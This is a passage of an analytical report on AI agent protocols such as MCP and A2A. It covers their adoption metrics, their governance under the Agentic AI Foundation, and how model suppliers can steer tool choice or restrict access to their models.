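IBM Research released a competing protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a month before Google released A2A. In August 2025 the ACP team wound down separate development and joined A2A. IBM's agent framework, BeeAI, now supports A2A. IBM was far richer than Anthropic and had a month's lead on Google, but that wasn't enough to establish ACP. IBM may have joined A2A because Google had already signed up many of the companies that IBM needed.

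A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations and use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The list of supporters is good evidence that rival suppliers accept A2A as a common protocol, but much weaker evidence of use, because an organisation can support a protocol without sending many messages through it. The number of tasks that agents hand over through A2A would be better evidence of use.

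### How much do people use MCP?

MCP's supporters cite SDK downloads more often than any other figure. Anthropic reported more than 97 million a month by the end of the first year. The project's own release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion for the main SDKs by July 2026.

Downloads can greatly overstate use. Many software teams test every change on a fresh virtual machine, which has to download all the code the program needs. A team that runs 100 such tests a day makes about 3,000 downloads a month, even if nobody uses its product, and about 170,000 teams like this would account for half a billion downloads. Installing a popular program that includes the SDK can also download it automatically, whether or not the user ever connects a tool. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download one copy and share it internally, but this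 error is probably smaller. The fivefold growth is more informative than the number of downloads, though it could partly reflect more automated testing.

Counts of actual calls are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August were 98 times the January level. It didn't give the January number, so the increase could have started from a low base. It also said the email service Resend had passed one million MCP calls in a month. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This figure may be the most useful because it compares agents with people doing the same thing, but it comes from one company with technically skilled customers.

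The number of servers, another common measure, depends heavily on what counts as a server. Anthropic reported 10,000 active servers after a year. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026 and found 148,919 different projects related to MCP, including clients and other software. They removed projects that were empty, inactive or without code, and kept only those with at least three stars (a kind of bookmark), three contributors or 50 saved changes. That left 33,319 projects, or 22%, of which only 3,703 met all three thresholds.

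Public counts also miss the servers that companies build for themselves. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, found that companies use these internal servers far more than public ones. Jeremiah Lowin, who created the server-building toolkit FastMCP, told the newsletter that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use and the many others get little. The public count may therefore overstate how many servers people use.

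A server may also offer only a small part of the service behind it. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official MCP servers, in which the median server's tools covered 19% of the operations available through the company's existing interface. A company can therefore support MCP without opening its whole service to agents.

### Concentration among MCP servers

The main study of concentration among servers is *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), from the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. The researchers took 2,874 servers from the directory PulseMCP and looked up each one's GitHub stars. They used an AI model to sort the servers into 15 categories, then checked the top 50 by hand.

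The top ten servers had 45.7% of all stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Three categories accounted for 72.6%: software engineering, databases and search, and computer and web browser control. The most popular server, Browser Use, had 61,000 stars. Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that, if left unchecked, a few servers and the services behind them could gain outsized control over what developers build with MCP.

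Stars are a rough guide to developers' attention. They don't measure downloads, calls, paying customers or use inside companies. A developer may star a project and never run it, or stop using it without removing the star. Stars also apply to a whole project, which may do much more than provide an MCP server. Browser Use, for example, is also a library that developers can use without MCP, so some of its stars probably have nothing to do with the protocol. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that stars don't necessarily measure popularity. They also used only one directory and left out projects containing several servers.

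Even a perfect measure of use would show power over particular tools, not over the protocol. None of the top ten servers came from Anthropic, but the ranking excluded projects with several servers, which would have removed Anthropic's original collection. Microsoft owns two of the ten, GitHub's server and the browser tool Playwright. Independent developers built others, including unofficial servers for the design programs Figma and Blender. Only three of the ten depended on a single online service that users couldn't replace with software on their own machines. Popularity alone wouldn't let the owners of the other seven cut users off, because people could keep running the copies they already had.

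### What decided the outcome?

The table compares the protocols and formats by the resources their sponsors had at the time. Only Fetch.ai's Agent Chat Protocol is from a much smaller company.

| Standard | Sponsor's resources at launch | Did rivals adopt it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins (March 2023) | OpenAI had a reported $10 billion commitment from Microsoft and the best-known chatbot | Only Microsoft, its investor, among large companies | Closed in April 2024 |
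| OpenAI's request format (2023) | The same | Yes, by copying it | Common among model suppliers |
| MCP (November 2024) | Anthropic had $8 billion in commitments from Amazon but fewer users than OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI and Google within five months | The usual way to connect AI applications to tools |
| ACP (March 2025) | IBM had annual revenue of about $63 billion | Not widely | Joined A2A in August 2025 |
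| A2A (April 2025) | Google's parent had annual revenue of about $350 billion | Yes, including Amazon and Microsoft | More than 150 supporting organisations, but little data on use |
| Agent Chat Protocol (before MCP) | Fetch.ai was much smaller than the others | Rarely | Used mainly on its own platform |

Among the large companies, more money didn't reliably make a protocol more successful. IBM's annual revenue was roughly sixty times Anthropic's when ACP came out, and OpenAI's plugins had a much larger audience than MCP's first version.

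Timing probably helped MCP a lot. In 2023 most people used models through chat, and the models were worse at choosing and calling tools. By late 2024 many programmers worked with AI assistants every day, and these assistants were far more useful if they could read a company's code and databases. Programmers are also unusually valuable early users, because they can write the servers that later users will need. This fits well with the theory that early adopters have extra influence over a standard.

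Simplicity is a limited explanation for MCP's spread. A company with an existing online service needed only two files to create a ChatGPT plugin, which was hardly more difficult than writing an MCP server. MCP differed from plugins more clearly in its openness. Anyone could write an MCP server, run it privately and connect it to any application that supported the protocol. Plugin developers at first needed an invitation from OpenAI, and their work then depended on OpenAI's store.

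It is harder to say how much a small company could have achieved. According to Dey and Viradecha, Fetch.ai's protocol predates both MCP and A2A, and it covers message types and sessions in some detail. But few people use it outside Fetch.ai's own platform, which had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. Its limited use is consistent with the idea that a protocol needs a rich sponsor, but the platform also relies on a blockchain, which many companies may not have wanted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money. All the successful standards in the table came from heavily funded companies, and no small company produced a close match for MCP.

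My best reading of these cases is that capital matters up to a point.

Capital pays for a leading model, an application with many users, and engineers who can keep a protocol working. Other companies are also more likely to build on a protocol if they expect its sponsor to last. Once a sponsor had enough capital for all this, extra money made little visible difference. Six cases can't establish this firmly, especially since the sponsors also differed in timing, openness and the kind of product they offered.

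Rivals' agreement to use a protocol is the factor that most closely matches whether it spread, but this is partly circular, because a protocol meant to connect products from different suppliers has succeeded when those suppliers use it. It is more useful to ask why OpenAI agreed to use a competitor's protocol, since Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts that the company with the most users will resist compatibility.

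OpenAI had little to lose by the time it agreed to support MCP. It had already shut down its plugins, and by adding one client it could reach every server that developers had written for Claude. MCP was free, worked with any model and left OpenAI in control of what happened inside ChatGPT. OpenAI might well have refused if Anthropic had charged for each call or reserved the best tools for Claude. These terms made MCP easy for rivals to accept, but they also gave Anthropic few ways to profit from rivals' use of it.

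## Does moving a protocol to a foundation end its founder's control?

Anthropic gave up some of its control over MCP when it moved the protocol to a foundation in December 2025, but two Anthropic employees still have the final say on the specification. The foundation, AAIF, decides other matters, such as how to spend members' money and which projects to accept, and eight companies hold most of the votes on those. Anthropic also has good reason not to use its veto against rivals, because MCP depends on their products supporting it. The protocol's largest revision so far suited the big cloud companies at least as well as it suited Anthropic.

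### Who runs the foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched AAIF with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. The eight top-tier members were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, also listed 18 Gold and 23 Silver members, for a total of 49.

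The Agentic AI Foundation's membership grew to 146 in February 2026, 190 in May and 247 in August. At its October conference, the foundation announced that it had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The table combines the tiers on the foundation's membership page with a count from its quarterly announcements. The count assumes that no member left or changed tier, and it is one short of 305.

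| Tier | Dues for Linux Foundation members | Members, October 2026 | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | About 50 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | About 195 | None guaranteed |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | About 51 | None, and no vote |

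A Platinum seat costs $350,000, which is very little for a large AI company. Anthropic takes in that much in under three minutes at its third-quarter rate. But AAIF limits the tier to eight members and all eight places are taken, so Meta or Nvidia couldn't buy a seat now unless a member left or the foundation raised the limit. Joining at the start mattered more than wealth, and Bloomberg has the same guaranteed seat as Google.

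The board handles strategy, the budget and membership policy, according to Techzine. Its chair, David Nalley, works for AWS. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) reported that Zhong Wu of Shopify had joined the board in January to represent the Gold members. If the board had no other voting seats, the Platinum companies held eight of its nine votes at that point.

The same eight companies each have a representative on the technical committee, which sets the entry requirements for new projects and reviews applications. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. A project needs votes from a majority of the whole committee, or five of the eight members, and then the board's approval. Anthropic therefore can't admit or block a project by itself, but the eight companies together could in principle reject one that threatened them all.

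AAIF has recently made it easier for young projects to join. Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, explains in *Catch Them Early* that it used to require wide use in production, which only projects that had "already won" could show. A new "Sandbox" stage accepts working software with some outside interest or a credible purpose. To move up, a project needs two unrelated organisations using it in production and code from at least two organisations over six months. Sandbox projects get no funding or marketing, so a small company with a rival protocol would gain a neutral home but would still have to find its own users.

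The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosted ten projects by late October, according to its *Projects* page. They include Agent Skills, a format for reusable instructions whose code is still in Anthropic's GitHub account, and Open Responses, a shared format for sending requests to models. A2A joined in August, but it was already at the Linux Foundation, so it only moved between two parts of the same organisation. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei depends heavily on the protocol, but as a Gold member it has only a share in an elected board seat.

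Control also depends on who owns the name. MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification, but the owner of a trademark can decide which versions use the name. The Linux Foundation normally holds the trademarks of the projects it hosts, but AAIF's project page carries the Linux Foundation's general trademark notice and doesn't list an owner for each name. If the usual practice applies to MCP, Anthropic couldn't leave and take the name with it.

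### Who decides on changes to MCP

The foundation's board doesn't write the protocol. The Linux Foundation often separates money from technical work in this way. For example, the Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025) sets up a fund to "raise, budget and spend" money for PyTorch and treats the technical project as a separate entity. MCP has its own rules, which it adopted in July 2025, before AAIF existed. A change to the protocol goes through these steps:

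1. Anyone can write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), but a maintainer has to sponsor it.
2. The author and the sponsor take it through drafting, review and a working implementation.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, settle contested questions.
4. The lead maintainers make the final decision and can veto anything.
5. Accepted changes go into a release candidate for developers to try, and then into a dated version of the specification.

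MCP's lead maintainers were originally its two creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. The current leads are Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who became a lead maintainer in 2026, after MCP moved to AAIF. Both current leads work for Anthropic, according to Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026), so the change of owner didn't bring in a lead maintainer from another company.

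The core maintainers are more mixed. They include Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton of Anthropic and Clare Liguori of AWS, but they can't outvote the lead maintainers. The Model Context Protocol's rules for contributors let the lead maintainers appoint core maintainers directly, approve the ones their colleagues nominate, and remove them.

Anthropic formally has no seat, because each role belongs to a person rather than an employer. The roles also have no time limit. If Soria Parra took a job at Google, he would keep his veto and Anthropic would have one lead maintainer instead of two. Anthropic's control therefore depends on keeping two employees, which fits Dokko and Rosenkopf's finding that influence in standards committees can move with the engineers who have it. While the two maintainers work at Anthropic, it pays them and can presumably tell them what to work on.

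The main limit on the veto is that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft could copy the specification, change it and publish it under another name. A company that did this alone would cut its users off from servers that supported only the original. But these three run some of the most popular AI applications, and if they moved together, many server developers would probably follow. Anthropic's employees can block a change that everyone else wants, but they would risk losing the users who make control of MCP valuable.

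### The July 2026 revision

The version dated 28 July 2026 made the biggest change since MCP began, mainly by removing sessions. Previously, a client started with a handshake in which it and the server exchanged lists of supported features. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request.

This worked well for one user with one server, but badly for large services. Suppose a company runs four identical machines and sends each request to one at random. Only the machine that issued the session number has a record of it, so three out of four later requests fail. The company could avoid this by always sending a client back to the same machine, or by making all four share their records. Jaiswal (2026) points out in *MCP 2026-07-28* that this extra work had nothing to do with MCP's purpose.

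Under the new version, every request carries the protocol version, the client's identity and the features it supports, so any of the four machines can answer. A client can check at any time what a server offers.

Companies that run MCP on a large scale had the most to gain from dropping sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's blog supported the change by citing the experience of Google Cloud, which runs MCP servers for several of its databases. AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare also host servers for other companies and would have had similar problems. Anthropic benefits as well, since a protocol that works badly at scale would eventually lose users.

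Developers of remote servers that kept information in sessions, such as the contents of a half-finished order, had to do most of the rebuilding. They had to store that information elsewhere and have the client send back a reference to it. The teams that maintain the software development kits, gateways and cloud services also had to update their products, and the foundation reported that many did so within days. A small company with a complicated server and few engineers probably found the change harder.

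The release candidate also marked three older features for removal. One of them, sampling, let a server run a model through the user's AI application. Servers that relied on it will need to call a model supplier directly and presumably pay for it, so the change may bring a little business to model companies, including Anthropic. It also simplifies the protocol, which is reason enough to make the change.

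A new policy, SEP-2596, requires a feature to stay in the MCP specification for at least 12 months after the maintainers mark it for removal. MCP had no formal policy before, and a change could break other companies' products without warning. The new policy limits whoever controls the specification, although the lead maintainers could presumably approve a proposal to change the policy.

OpenAI had a clearer role in a second case, MCP Apps, which launched in January 2026 and lets a tool show charts, forms and other interactive displays inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's app toolkit and an independent project, MCP-UI. Nalley says the move to AAIF made this collaboration possible. But MCP Apps launched only seven weeks after the foundation did, so some of the work probably began before the foundation existed, and OpenAI had supported MCP since March 2025.

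In both cases, Anthropic's rivals got changes they wanted, but neither case shows what happens when they and Anthropic disagree. Rejected proposals would be better evidence of that.

### Neutral home or closed club?

AAIF calls itself a neutral home for agent standards. It argues that the direct competitors among A2A's more than 150 supporting organisations would stay together only if none of them controlled the protocol. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly think the number of members matters less than protocols' early move to a "neutral institutional setting" with lasting processes for managing versions and changes. Most of these researchers work for Microsoft, which has a Platinum seat. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) says having A2A and MCP in one place could make it easier for businesses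 to choose models on cost and performance.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) are much more worried. In *Agentic AI*, they studied four older technologies that also promised to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. They argue that companies often used technical choices to settle disputes about whose interests these tools served, and that users then found those choices hard to challenge.

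Ad blockers are their clearest example. Extensions for Google's Chrome browser could once inspect each request a web page made and cancel it. Google replaced this with a system in which extensions must submit their blocking rules in advance and can have only a limited number active. Google cited security and performance, and it didn't ban any ad blocker, but the change made ad blockers in Chrome less capable. One of the most popular, uBlock Origin, still works fully in Firefox, which kept the old system.

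Spam filtering went differently. Volunteers used to run public lists of known spammers, and people could see the criteria and dispute a listing. Large email companies later replaced much of this system with filters trained on private data. Inboxes improved a lot, but a small organisation whose messages go missing now has little way to find out why or to object. Gamba and colleagues conclude that a product can get better for each user while users as a group lose influence over it.

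They think three conditions protect that ability. Outsiders must be able to see what the technology does, people must be able to run alternatives on infrastructure the dominant company doesn't control, and there must be a formal way to challenge decisions. They find that MCP partly meets the first two. The project publishes its design discussions, and anyone can run their own client and servers. However, most people use agents hosted by a provider. The provider decides which servers the agent may call, and only the provider can read a full record of what the agent did.

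They find almost nothing that meets the third condition. Anyone can comment on a proposal, but user groups have no formal standing at AAIF, and nobody can appeal against a change on the grounds that it harms users. Mozilla and the American standards agency NIST joined in October as Associates, which gives them no vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, so a non-profit that can pay $200,000 can have a say in electing a board member. Gamba and colleagues point out that the web's main standards body ranks users' interests above those of browser makers, and that the Internet Architecture Board has a similar rule.

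Their account of the board is less convincing. They write that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals to change MCP, but under the project's rules the maintainers decide, and the tiers affect money, membership and new projects. Control of the specification is therefore narrower than they suggest, because two employees of one company have the final say, not representatives of eight companies. It also means that a board seat alone wouldn't give user groups a vote on the protocol.

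The comparison with Chrome also has limits. Google could change how extensions worked because it controlled a browser that most people used. MCP's maintainers can remove a feature from the specification, but not from ChatGPT or from a server that someone else runs. Companies that host agents could also still refuse a particular server, whoever governed the protocol.

### When Meta gave up PyTorch

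*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025), a study of PyTorch, gives the best available evidence on what changes when a company moves a project to a foundation. Meta had let anyone use and modify PyTorch for years, but it controlled the project's direction until September 2022, when it transferred governance to the Linux Foundation. The founding board members were AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Other companies' right to use the software stayed the same, so the study could separate the effect of control from the effect of access.

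A company that invests in making its products work with another company's software faces what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a chip maker spends $10 million making its chips work well with PyTorch. If Meta controls PyTorch, it could later change the software to suit another chip, or demand something in return for not doing so. The chip maker can't get its $10 million back, so it may decide not to spend the money. Transferring control to a foundation should reduce this fear. The transfer should matter less to a company that only uses PyTorch to build an app, since it has less to lose.

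Yue and Nagle collected the GitHub contributions of 4,138 people between April 2020 and September 2023. About a third worked for Meta, and they made over 70% of the code changes. Another 964 worked for 72 other important companies and made about 7%. The rest included many occasional contributors, and Yue and Nagle used them as a comparison group in some tests.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed. If company engineers' activity rose by 30% after the transfer and the comparison group's rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be roughly 25 percentage points. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as growing interest in AI. As a further check, Yue and Nagle also looked at contributors to TensorFlow, a rival framework that Google still controlled. The transfer surprised most people outside Meta, so other companies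 are unlikely to have changed their plans in advance.

Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. The increase came from chip makers, while app developers and cloud companies contributed at about the same rate as before. Meta's own participation rose at first and then fell sharply. The total number of contributors increased only slightly. These results fit the hold-up explanation well, since the companies with the most to fear from Meta's control increased their participation the most.

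However, outside companies started with only 7% of code changes. If the 25% increase applied to that share, it would add less than 2% to the project's total, and a fall of under 3% in Meta's contributions would cancel it out. Nagle's research group also receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, though neither had a role in the study's design or analysis.

For MCP, the closest equivalent to the chip makers would be companies whose products must keep working with the protocol, such as cloud companies that host servers and owners of rival AI applications. The study suggests these companies would put more work into MCP after the move to AAIF, while businesses that only connect a database or two would behave much as before. Google Cloud's interest in the July revision and OpenAI's work on MCP Apps are consistent with this. But both companies adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it,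 so fear of hold-up can't have been a very large obstacle for them.

The study's data on who contributed can't show who got their way. Yue and Nagle note that control can also come from expertise and past work, which a founder's engineers keep after a transfer. Contribution counts are an even weaker guide to control of a protocol than of a large program like PyTorch. A company can write thousands of lines of code for MCP's development kits without affecting anyone's position, while one sentence in the specification can force every server developer to rebuild their servers.

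## Can AI companies shape how firms work even when protocols are open?

An open protocol makes it easier to change AI suppliers, but the company that runs an agent can still steer work towards particular tools. Model companies have also restricted several coding tools since 2025 without changing any protocol. The affected toolmakers usually had a substitute, so this power has clear limits. Firms that let a supplier host the whole agent probably have more to lose.

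### The case for open protocols, and the reply

*Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) is most concerned about "context", the data that makes an AI application useful to a particular person or project. It includes files, past conversations and preferences. An application with more context gives better answers, which attract more users, who supply more context. If only one company can use that data, its users lose the benefit when they leave. With MCP, a firm can connect the same files and databases to any AI application, so it can change models and keep its context.

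This works only for data that a service exposes. In 2025 OpenAI didn't let other developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even if the user agreed. *Protocols and Power* (2025), a longer version of the article by the same three researchers, suggests that AI applications act as MCP servers as well as clients, so that a rival could request what they remember about a user. The researchers would consider penalties for companies that lock this data in. They think open protocols need help from rules about data, which is a more modest position than the first article's title suggests.

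*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) makes the opposing case. It considers software companies that serve one field, such as law or accounting, and are deciding whether to give up their own user interface and become a tool that general agents call. Such a company would depend for customers on the owner of the orchestrator, the software that chooses which tools to call. The owner could build a competing tool, change which tools its agent tries first, or learn from the traffic how to do without the specialist. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), by the same authors, adds that a protocol can specify how software describes and calls a tool, but usually leaves the orchestrator to select, rank and replace tools.

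These arguments are more compatible than they look. Moure and colleagues want customers to be able to switch AI applications, while Hydari and Muzaffar worry about toolmakers who can reach customers only through those applications. If customers can leave easily, an application owner that picks poor tools will lose business. This protects toolmakers only if customers notice the poor choices, which is harder when an agent chooses the tools.

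### What happened on the web

Both sides can claim the web as a precedent. Anyone can publish a website using HTTP or run a mail server using SMTP, the protocol for sending email, so new companies could reach users without an established company's permission. But Moure and colleagues acknowledge that Google became the dominant provider of both email and web browsers.

*Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (Schulzrinne, 2021) puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, at roughly 7,800 for desktop search. Google's 87% share alone accounts for 87² = 7,569 of that, although nobody needs Google's permission to use HTTP. Email shows how a service can keep users despite an open protocol. A Gmail user can write to anyone, but has to give up their address to leave Gmail completely. American telephone companies, by contrast, must let customers keep their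 numbers when they switch providers, which Schulzrinne says helped mobile and internet phone companies compete.

Android may be a closer precedent, because a rich company sponsored it. The Social Science Research Council's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) describes how Google made the basic operating system open source but kept control of popular apps such as Maps and the Play Store. Phone makers that wanted any of these apps had to install all of them and make some Google services the default. Many other apps relied on Google's software, so a phone without it was hard to sell. In 2018 the European Union ruled that much of this was illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion.

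The web is good evidence that a company can dominate services built on a protocol it doesn't own. It is weaker evidence about the role of capital, since Google was small when it began to win in search. Google was rich by the time it set these terms for Android, but it also had apps that phone makers badly wanted.

### Choosing among three travel tools

Suppose the staff of an engineering firm book 1,000 train trips a month through an agent. Three booking tools support MCP and sell the same tickets. Tool A belongs to the orchestrator's owner and charges £60 for a typical trip. B and C are independent and charge £50 and £55. The owner could favour A at several points:

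1. **Connection:** It can switch A on for every customer and make an administrator add B and C.
2. **Shortlist:** If the agent has hundreds of tools, software may search them and show the model only a few. The owner can design that search so that it often misses C.
3. **Choice:** It can put A at the top of the list, tell the model to prefer it, or train the model on more examples that use it.
4. **Speed:** It can run A beside the agent in its own data centre, while requests to B and C have to travel elsewhere and back.
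5. **Approval:** It can let A book immediately but ask the employee to confirm every booking with B or C.
6. **Results:** It can show A's trains first or leave out the price comparison.
7. **Payment:** It can charge B and C a fee for each sale, which A effectively pays to itself.
8. **Replacement:** It can study which trips people book through B and C, then copy their best features.

The owner could do all of this and still comply with MCP. If A received 70% of the bookings, B 20% and C 10%, the firm would pay £57,500 a month, compared with £50,000 if the agent always chose B.

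The firm could take back most of these decisions by running its own orchestrator. Ordinary code could request a price from each of the three tools and book the cheapest, so the model chooses nothing. The owner therefore has much more power over customers who use a hosted agent without modifying it. This is close to the "thick waist" that Klein and Wieczorek treat as an exception to their optimistic model.

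Hosted agents, whose control loop runs on the supplier's servers, have become more common. Developers once ran this loop on their own machines and called a supplier only for the model's replies. The Social Science Research Council notes that OpenAI moved the loop to its own servers with its Responses API in March 2025, and that Google later did something similar. OpenAI's web and file search can then run close to the agent, while a call to an outside MCP server requires a round trip. If each round trip added 0.2 seconds, a task with 50 calls would take ten seconds longer. The Council gives no measurements of the actual delay, and suggests that suppliers could remove it by letting developers host their own MCP servers beside the agent.

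There is also some evidence that owners can't easily charge for access. Hydari and Muzaffar mention that OpenAI introduced a small merchant fee in 2025 for purchases completed inside ChatGPT. By 2026, it was recommending that most developers send customers to an outside checkout, and it limited payment inside ChatGPT to selected partners or tests.

### How much the defaults matter

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models choose between equivalent tools. The study used ten groups of five tools, such as five weather services, with 100 requests per group that any of its tools could handle. Each model received every request five times, with a different tool listed first each time. A model with no preference would pick each tool 20% of the time.

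They measured bias as

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i and K is the number of tools. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. For the travel tools, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it is ½ × (0.367 + 0.133 + 0.233), or about 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average preference for particular tools was also 0.37, though it was choosing among five.

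The order in which tools were listed also affected which one a model chose. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.50 for bias towards particular positions. If all of that bias favoured the top position, the tool there would get 70% of the calls instead of 20%. How closely a tool's description matched the request had the strongest influence on the choice, and small changes to descriptions could shift it. After extra training on text about one tool, a small model became more biased towards that tool's provider.

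Nobody was deliberately steering these models, so the experiment shows how much influence an owner could have but not that owners use it. The models are also old, and larger models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones. But GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen model mostly favoured the same tools, so a toolmaker that one model disfavoured would have gained little if customers had switched to another.

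Blankenstein and colleagues reduced the bias by selecting the suitable tools and then choosing one at random. That would be fair to the three travel companies, but the engineering firm would pay about £55,000 a month, still £5,000 more than if it always chose the cheapest.

AI companies have a harder time steering work when someone has to answer for the result. An employee can check a train booking in seconds, but an auditor's opinion needs evidence, a review and a qualified person's signature. Hydari and Muzaffar expect specialist companies to keep more power in such work, because an orchestrator that copied the output would still lack the records and authority behind it. They illustrate the theory with cases from several professions but don't test it with data. They accept that specialists can lose this protection, as happened when software took over much of legal document review.

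### Who writes the instructions?

AGENTS.md is one of the two formats at AAIF that come closest to a shared workflow standard for agents. An AGENTS.md file might tell a coding agent which tests to run before it finishes. OpenAI developed the format with Google, Cursor and other makers of coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, but a single line in that file can import the contents of AGENTS.md.

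Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and published it as an open format two months later. A skill is a folder with a name, a description and instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent first reads only the names and descriptions, then opens the full instructions when a task needs them. An insurer could write a skill that lists the documents a claim needs and the conditions for referring the claim to a person. Rivals have adopted the format, including OpenAI for its coding agent, Codex, and Microsoft for Visual Studio Code.

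These formats give the companies that created them little control over how firms work, because they mostly specify where the instructions go. The insurer decides what goes in its claims skill and can take the file to another supplier. It would have to retest the skill, since another model may interpret the same sentence differently. It would also have to rewrite any part that relies on one product's commands.

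The bigger problem may be keeping track of the instructions. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the work a firm accumulates when it puts business rules in prompts instead of properly managed systems. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve claims above £5,000 and has written this rule into 40 prompts. If it raises the limit to £7,500, it has to find, change and test all 40, and any it misses will keep applying the old limit. A shared file format doesn't prevent this, and the insurer would have the problem even if it never changed supplier.

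Suppliers have more influence over approval steps, which MCP leaves to each application. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 such applications on GitHub. Of these, 90.8% logged at least some activity and 77.2% had controls for switching servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% had a step that held back a tool call until a person approved it. An AI model did most of the sorting, and companies' private software may differ from public projects. Still, this variation suggests that no supplier's approval method had become a de facto standard.

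Coding agents also come with default ways of planning, testing and deciding when to stop. A firm that accepts these defaults adopts the supplier's method, perhaps without anyone discussing it. But users invent methods too. In late 2025 many developers began using a plugin named after the Simpsons character Ralph Wiggum, which feeds Claude's failures back to it until the code passes its tests. According to VentureBeat, the plugin did more than Anthropic's official updates to make Claude Code popular.

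Even when protocols are open, the supplier of an agent can change what it will do. *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026) reports that around 27 October 2026, Anthropic added a rule on its servers that stops Claude Code from recreating specific existing video games. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the rule had also blocked legitimate work, including security research, and asked for reports of mistakes. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports developers' complaints that the rule has no exemption for commissioned work. A studio presumably can't lift the rule by editing its own AGENTS.md file, but it can use a different coding agent.

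| Part of the workflow | Who controls it | Do rivals support it? | What a firm loses by changing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Written by OpenAI and other toolmakers, now at AAIF | Yes, though Claude Code began with its own file | Very little |
| Agent Skills | Written by Anthropic, now at AAIF | Yes, including OpenAI and Microsoft | Time spent on testing, plus any product-specific parts |
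| Approval settings | The maker of each application | No common method | The settings, which it has to rebuild |
| Hosted agent | The supplier | They offer their own versions | Code written for that supplier and access to its built-in tools |
| Memory | Usually the supplier | Only in part | Whatever it can't export |

### When model companies restrict access

Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says that in June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that offered models from several companies. Windsurf had wanted to keep recommending the Claude models and was willing to pay for them.

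Anthropic's stated reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude was that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also cited a shortage of compute. Windsurf looked for capacity from other providers, let customers use their own Anthropic accounts and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Paying users had direct access to Claude again by 16 July. By then OpenAI's deal had collapsed and Cognition had agreed to buy Windsurf, which fits Kaplan's explanation about OpenAI.

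Anthropic has also restricted competitors' own use of Claude. It withdrew OpenAI's access in August 2025, and xAI staff lost theirs in January 2026. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. Chinese companies reportedly got around a separate ban. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* mentions overseas subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud among the methods.

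The restrictions on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, affected ordinary customers more. OpenCode let people use their Claude subscriptions by making its requests look as if they came from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026, saying that such tools caused errors it couldn't diagnose. Developers suspected that money was the bigger reason. One wrote on the forum Hacker News that a month of heavy use could easily cost over $1,000 at Anthropic's normal rates, while its top subscription cost $200 a month.

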